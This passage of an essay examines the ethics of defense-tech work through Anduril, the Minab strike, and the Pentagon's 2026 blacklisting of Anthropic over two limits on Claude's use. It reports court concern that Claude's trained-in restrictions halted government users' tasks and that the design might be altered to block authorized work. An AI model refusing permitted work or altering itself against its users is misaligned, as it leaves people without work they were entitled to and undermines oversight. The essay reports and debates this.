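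Cohen reported for CNN in July, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the military had believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Databases contained warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The military also held off on the detailed intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. A US official told CNN that the separate Pentagon investigation was meant to replace it.

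The UN experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. They found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. If the experts are right about the aim point, the weapon was accurate, and the children died because someone aimed it at the school.

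That is a serious difficulty for Stephens's version of just war theory, which depends mostly on accuracy. He does ask "how good is the information", and in Minab it was years old. But a better product might not have saved the school either, because commanders overrode the warnings that already existed. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it only copies what militaries already do. Witnesses also told Congress in September that having a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve a strike before a machine carries it out, may not ensure real control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

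Lewis added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so they don't get them. A contractor that builds to the Pentagon's specifications has to wait for the request, but Anduril develops products at its own expense and could include such features without being asked. If it did, and could show that they worked, Stephens would have a much stronger claim to be doing the work better than a replacement would.

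### Whether Anduril does it best

Minab says nothing about Anduril's own products, since Maven is Palantir's system. Anduril's record is mixed, and its worst results come from combat.

Ukraine's security service stopped using Altius drones in 2024, according to RazomUA's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems*. Russian jamming often cut their communications, and they failed to hit targets. Anduril's Ghost reconnaissance drone also had trouble with jamming, according to The Defense Post, which contrasts these reports with Luckey's claim that Altius had destroyed "hundreds of millions of dollars" of Russian equipment. Britain nevertheless announced a £30 million contract in March 2025 to send Ukraine more Altius drones, according to DroneXL (2025).

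Several failures in tests and exercises became public in late 2025:

- In January 2025 a Ghost X, the improved model, crashed during an Army exercise in Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor fault and said it had fixed it.
- In May more than a dozen Navy drone boats running Lattice, Anduril's control software, shut themselves down after failing to follow instructions.
- In August a mechanical fault damaged the engine of the Fury uncrewed fighter before a planned test flight, and an interceptor drone crashed in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire.
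- In November two Altius drones crashed in tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, one after a nosedive of 8,000 feet.

OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* describes an Air Force test summary that reported the Eglin crashes. Anduril replied, in The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, that "We do fail … a lot", but in only a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests. A spokesperson told Reuters that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, without giving details. This is a reasonable defense of failures in testing. Companies that test often will crash often, and a few crashes are hard to interpret without the number of comparable flights or the failure rate of a rival's drone.

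It doesn't answer the reports from Ukraine, where the drones faced a real enemy. A Ukrainian deputy prime minister said in November 2024 that 96 percent of the million drones sent to the front that year were made in Ukraine, according to Reuters. Many of those are probably cheaper and simpler than Altius, so the figure doesn't measure quality. But it does show that someone else built drones for that war, in far greater numbers than Anduril and other Western companies did.

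Anduril's surveillance towers on the US-Mexico border have sold better. Defense Daily's *CBP Awards Anduril $363 Million For Extended Range Surveillance Towers* reports that the border agency ordered more than 200 long-range towers in December 2025, in addition to more than 350 standard ones already deployed. This repeat order is weaker evidence of a satisfied customer than repeat orders usually are, because under a 2025 law Anduril had become the only approved supplier of border towers, as the agency confirmed to The Intercept (2025).

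### Profit, and what the argument could excuse

That monopoly also strengthens the objection that Stephens profits from his own argument. He blames the primes' lack of innovation on a market closed to newcomers, but Anduril is now the only company selling towers in a closed market of its own. He has said that cheap drones save taxpayers money when the military loses them, which is a good answer if the drones work. But it's an argument for buying a particular product, and his large stake in Anduril is a reason to want independent evidence that the product works.

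A more basic objection is that "someone's going to do that anyway" could excuse almost any work. A Chinese company could have built the censored search engine that Google was developing in 2018, and other smugglers could move banned chips to China. Stephens condemns Americans who help China, so he can't think that work is justified just because someone else would do it. The work has to be acceptable on other grounds first. He seems to accept this, since he also appeals to just war theory, and when Swisher pressed him on the ethics of AI weapons he said it was something "I don't feel absolved from personally".

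The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic version of the problem in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to a man without those scruples, who will pursue the research more eagerly. Judged only by the consequences, taking the job seems right. Williams objected that this reasoning treats George's deepest commitments as one more item to weigh, when he has built his life around them. A Google engineer who refused to work on Maven could make the same objection, even knowing that Palantir would take the contract.

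George's case also suggests that people with scruples should take the job because of those scruples, which is a stronger argument than the one Stephens gave WIRED. Bateman and Manson report that Cukor, who admires Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has called some of Karp's public comments about killing "unfortunate". More reluctant engineers might have built a more careful system, but only if the Pentagon had let them act on their reluctance once they had the contract.

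## Who decides how the military uses the technology

Stephens told WIRED in 2024 that an elected government sets the limits on weapons and that companies follow them. He doesn't think a supplier's moral objections should decide how the military uses a product. He can therefore ask engineers to build a weapon even if they don't approve of every war in which it may be used. Voters can remove the people who give the orders but not Anduril's board. If the government doesn't set those limits, engineers have to judge the likely uses for themselves before they take the job.

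A company can refuse military work, as Google did with Maven. It can also supply the military but limit how the product is used in the contract. Or it can agree to "any lawful use", a contract term that lets the military use the product for anything the law allows. Stephens's premise supports this last option. The protesters of 2018 wanted Google to refuse, so contractual limits got little attention until 2026, when the Pentagon fell out with a company already working for it.

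### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was a willing supplier. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine chooses and strikes targets by itself. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while those limits were in force.

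In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic that it would put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, only if the company dropped every limit on Claude's use. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this a general rule by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance on different grounds. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. An engineer at Anduril might give the same manufacturer's warning about a drone. On surveillance he objected to the state of the law, writing that AI allows things "existing law was not written to address". This second objection is a political judgment, and it is the one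 that conflicts with Stephens's premise.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel a company to supply the government. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

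On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation, which bars a supplier from military contracts. The government had previously reserved it for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He added that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even in work unrelated to defense. He wrote that Anthropic's real aim was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

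The best evidence for that accusation comes from Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials call the company in real time whenever they needed an exception to one of the limits. Such calls would have loosened Anthropic's terms by offering a way around a ban that already applied, though no commander would want to wait on a call to a software company during an attack. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. He did not identify anything the company did to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract language, "I think we are very close here."

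### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Judge Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished it for criticizing official views on AI, had given it no proper chance to respond first, and had misused the law on supply-chain risks. Her ruling permanently blocked the supply-chain risk designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor by lawful means, the trade news site MeriTalk reported.

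The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel exclusion 2–1 on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the department considered authorized (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In the majority's view, the company was excluded for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to the law blog Notice & Comment.

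The courts differed partly because they were applying different statutes. The one before Lin concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the one before the appeals court covers "any person", which is easier to apply to an American company. The judges also emphasized different facts. Lin found that the military limits existed only as written terms, because Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do and can't alter or shut down a model once it is in use. The D.C. Circuit stressed the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had stopped tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". Lin described one such incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The majority's worry is reasonable for a product that might refuse an order in the middle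 of an operation, but it is a weak reason to fear a contract clause, because a clause can't stop the model from working.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic warned in its petition that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive since 2018. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out, and in September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers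 by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

The ruling could work against what Stephens wants. CCIA, a technology trade association, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. A young company with doubts about some military uses now has a reason to avoid the Pentagon entirely, because if it never bids, it will never have to refuse a contract term.

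### What Stephens and Luckey made of it

Stephens spoke at the Hill and Valley Forum less than a month after the break, and Responsible Statecraft wrote that his speech appeared to be aimed at the dispute. He warned that the country's character would change irreversibly the moment "the government accedes to the demands of tech". He also said there was nothing wrong with abstaining. These remarks imply that he would accept a company that gives the military nothing, but object to one that offers a great deal with two conditions attached.

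That can be defended. A company that stays out leaves the Pentagon free to plan without it, while one that joins can become hard to remove and use that to bargain. Claude was already part of the Maven system used in the war with Iran, and even the order to drop it allowed six months for the change. Michael said on CNBC that the Pentagon would make exceptions if a sensitive operation needed longer. Dependence on a supplier is therefore a real problem, but the usual remedy is a second supplier, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many.

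Stephens also criticized the government. Munis reports that he said it had to explain its policies better and learn more about technology, and that he rejected both overregulation and a "blank check" for Silicon Valley. His model was Franklin Roosevelt's enlistment of Ford to build B-24 bombers in the Second World War.

When The Free Press published Stephens's essay six days later, its introduction called 27 February "a flash point in the cold war between Silicon Valley and Washington". It described technologists who want control over their creations and don't trust the government, and policymakers wary of an "unelected tech oligarchy". Arena later asked Stephens whether the Anthropic affair pointed to a cold war. He didn't think so, and spoke of "misunderstandings on both sides". He said that the technology industry believes it operates with "relative impunity", that the government believes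 it doesn't really need the industry, and that both are wrong. He thought the gap between them had shrunk within a couple of months, and mentioned a White House policy document on relations between the Pentagon and the AI companies.

"Misunderstandings" doesn't describe this dispute well, because by February the two sides had traded draft contract language for almost three months and each knew exactly what the other wanted. Stephens's example, that the government "smacked" Microsoft for forcing its web browser on customers, doesn't fit well either. The government sued Microsoft under antitrust law and had to prove its claims to a judge, whereas Hegseth punished Anthropic first and gave the reasons afterwards.

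Luckey took a harder line, backing the blacklisting and saying he would have been more forceful, according to Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic*. He argued that if every supplier wrote its own rules, the Pentagon would face a "patchwork" and have to check each operation and each tool against five companies' limits. He also wanted the chain of command, not companies, to be responsible for the use of force.

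He then undercut much of this by saying that someone "probably could have gotten something equivalent to those policies" by putting the case in the right way and not offending the wrong people. Anthropic's rival OpenAI did reach an agreement with the Pentagon and says its contract provides for the same safeguards, though Amodei called them "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. If a more tactful company could have gotten equivalent limits, the limits can't have been intolerable. That is uncomfortably close to Lin's finding that the government made an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance".

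Many people with defense experience disagreed with Luckey. Former service secretaries, retired senior officers and Leon Panetta, a former secretary of defense, supported Anthropic in the Washington case, as did employees of OpenAI and Google. The D.C. Circuit lists only one outside brief for the government. Anthropic's supporters didn't necessarily agree with its two limits, since a person can think the Pentagon should be free to use the technology in any lawful way and still object to how it treated a company that refused. At the forum where Stephens spoke, an executive whose company serves AI data centers told Responsible Statecraft that the blacklisting was "ridiculous". Another, from a venture capital firm that invests in defense, said companies were keeping their criticism quiet to stay on good terms with the administration.

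### Google comes back

Google was returning to military work while Anthropic was being pushed out. In February 2025 it removed its promise not to build AI for weapons, the main concession its employees had won in 2018. Its executives explained the new principles partly by saying that democracies should lead in AI, which is close to what Luckey and Stephens had argued in their op-ed. In 2026 Google took a contract for classified military work.

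About 600 employees signed a letter of protest, a number that later rose to about 1,000. Their main argument, which was new, was that Google can't monitor what the military does with its AI on a classified network, so it can't enforce limits on its use. The facts before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California support this argument, at least for Anthropic, which couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its terms.

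If a seller can't check how the military uses its technology, any limits it sets depend on the military's good faith. The Google signers conclude from this that the company should stay out of classified work, while Stephens could argue that the government may as well set the limits. But a term that the seller can't check may still do some good. Officials generally try to keep to contracts, and an inspector or a whistleblower can point to a clause. The Pentagon also fought hard over two clauses, which suggests that they mattered to it.

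The protest did not stop Google this time. In 2018, a protest with more than 4,000 signatures helped end a contract and produce a public promise. Eight years later, about a quarter as many people signed, though the company's workforce was much larger. Some objectors may have left or been afraid to sign. Management also knew by then that it could survive a protest and that its competitors wanted the same business.

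Workers at the big AI companies have not given up, as OpenAI and Google employees showed when they filed a court brief, but they filed it to back a competitor's management. The refusal that caused the Pentagon real trouble in 2026 came from a chief executive. That may be why Stephens now warns about a "tyranny of technologists", whereas in 2018 he and Luckey wrote about engineers who signed petitions.

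### Whether companies should defer

Stephens's strongest argument is that nobody elected the technologists. Amodei's views on surveillance may be wise, but his customers can't vote him out. A company with the best AI model could extract promises from the government that no voter approved, and the promises would be no more democratic if they were humane.

Declining to sell something isn't governing, though. Anthropic did not try to stop the Pentagon from buying an autonomous weapon elsewhere. "Elected government" also includes several institutions that disagreed with one another. The rule on any lawful use came from a memo by Hegseth, an appointed official, not from a vote in Congress. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that by July a defense bill in Congress included language forbidding the government from designating a domestic company a supply-chain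 risk for declining contract terms. An engineer who wanted to defer to elected government that month would have had to choose between the administration and the bill's drafters.

Sellers ordinarily set terms, and Anduril did something similar when it ruled out lethal weapons in 2018. Stephens could answer that a company may choose what it makes but not how the customer uses it. That distinction works for Ford's bombers, because a manufacturer that objects to bombing can decline to build them. It works badly for a general AI model, because the same model can summarize a budget and sift through Americans' messages. Its maker can't leave out the ability to do surveillance, so terms of use are the closest it can come to the choice Anduril made.

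Luckey's worry about a patchwork of rules remains the best reply. It applies most strongly to many detailed rules that differ between suppliers, or to rules that require a phone call in the middle of an operation. Two bans that planners know about a year in advance burden them much less.

The word "lawful" is also a problem, because an act can be legal and wrong, and in classified work the government's own lawyers usually decide what is legal long before a court sees it. The UN experts and the White House already disagree about the strike on the school in Minab. Stephens can fairly say that this problem applies to every weapon the United States has ever bought, and that commanders must obey the laws of war whoever the supplier is. He can also say that Congress should fill the gaps Amodei sees in surveillance law, because otherwise Americans' privacy would depend on which company won the contract.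 Both replies are good, but neither gives a company a reason to help with the surveillance while Congress decides.

Stephens doesn't expect much from Congress. "These days, the government isn't legislating much of anything at all," he told the forum. He meant this as a criticism, but it weakens his own premise. If Congress doesn't write new rules, a company that follows the government's limits is in practice following whatever the current administration decides. So although Stephens rejects a blank check for Silicon Valley, his position leaves the Pentagon with nearly unlimited discretion over how it uses the technology.

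Stephens could reply that the Constitution and the laws of war already set limits, and that he wants Washington and Silicon Valley to work out the rest together. But in the same speech, as Munis summarizes it, he urged officials to think about how to use technology instead of controlling it, even though his premise depends on government control. If Congress passed a law on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, engineers could at least read the limits before deciding whether to trust them.
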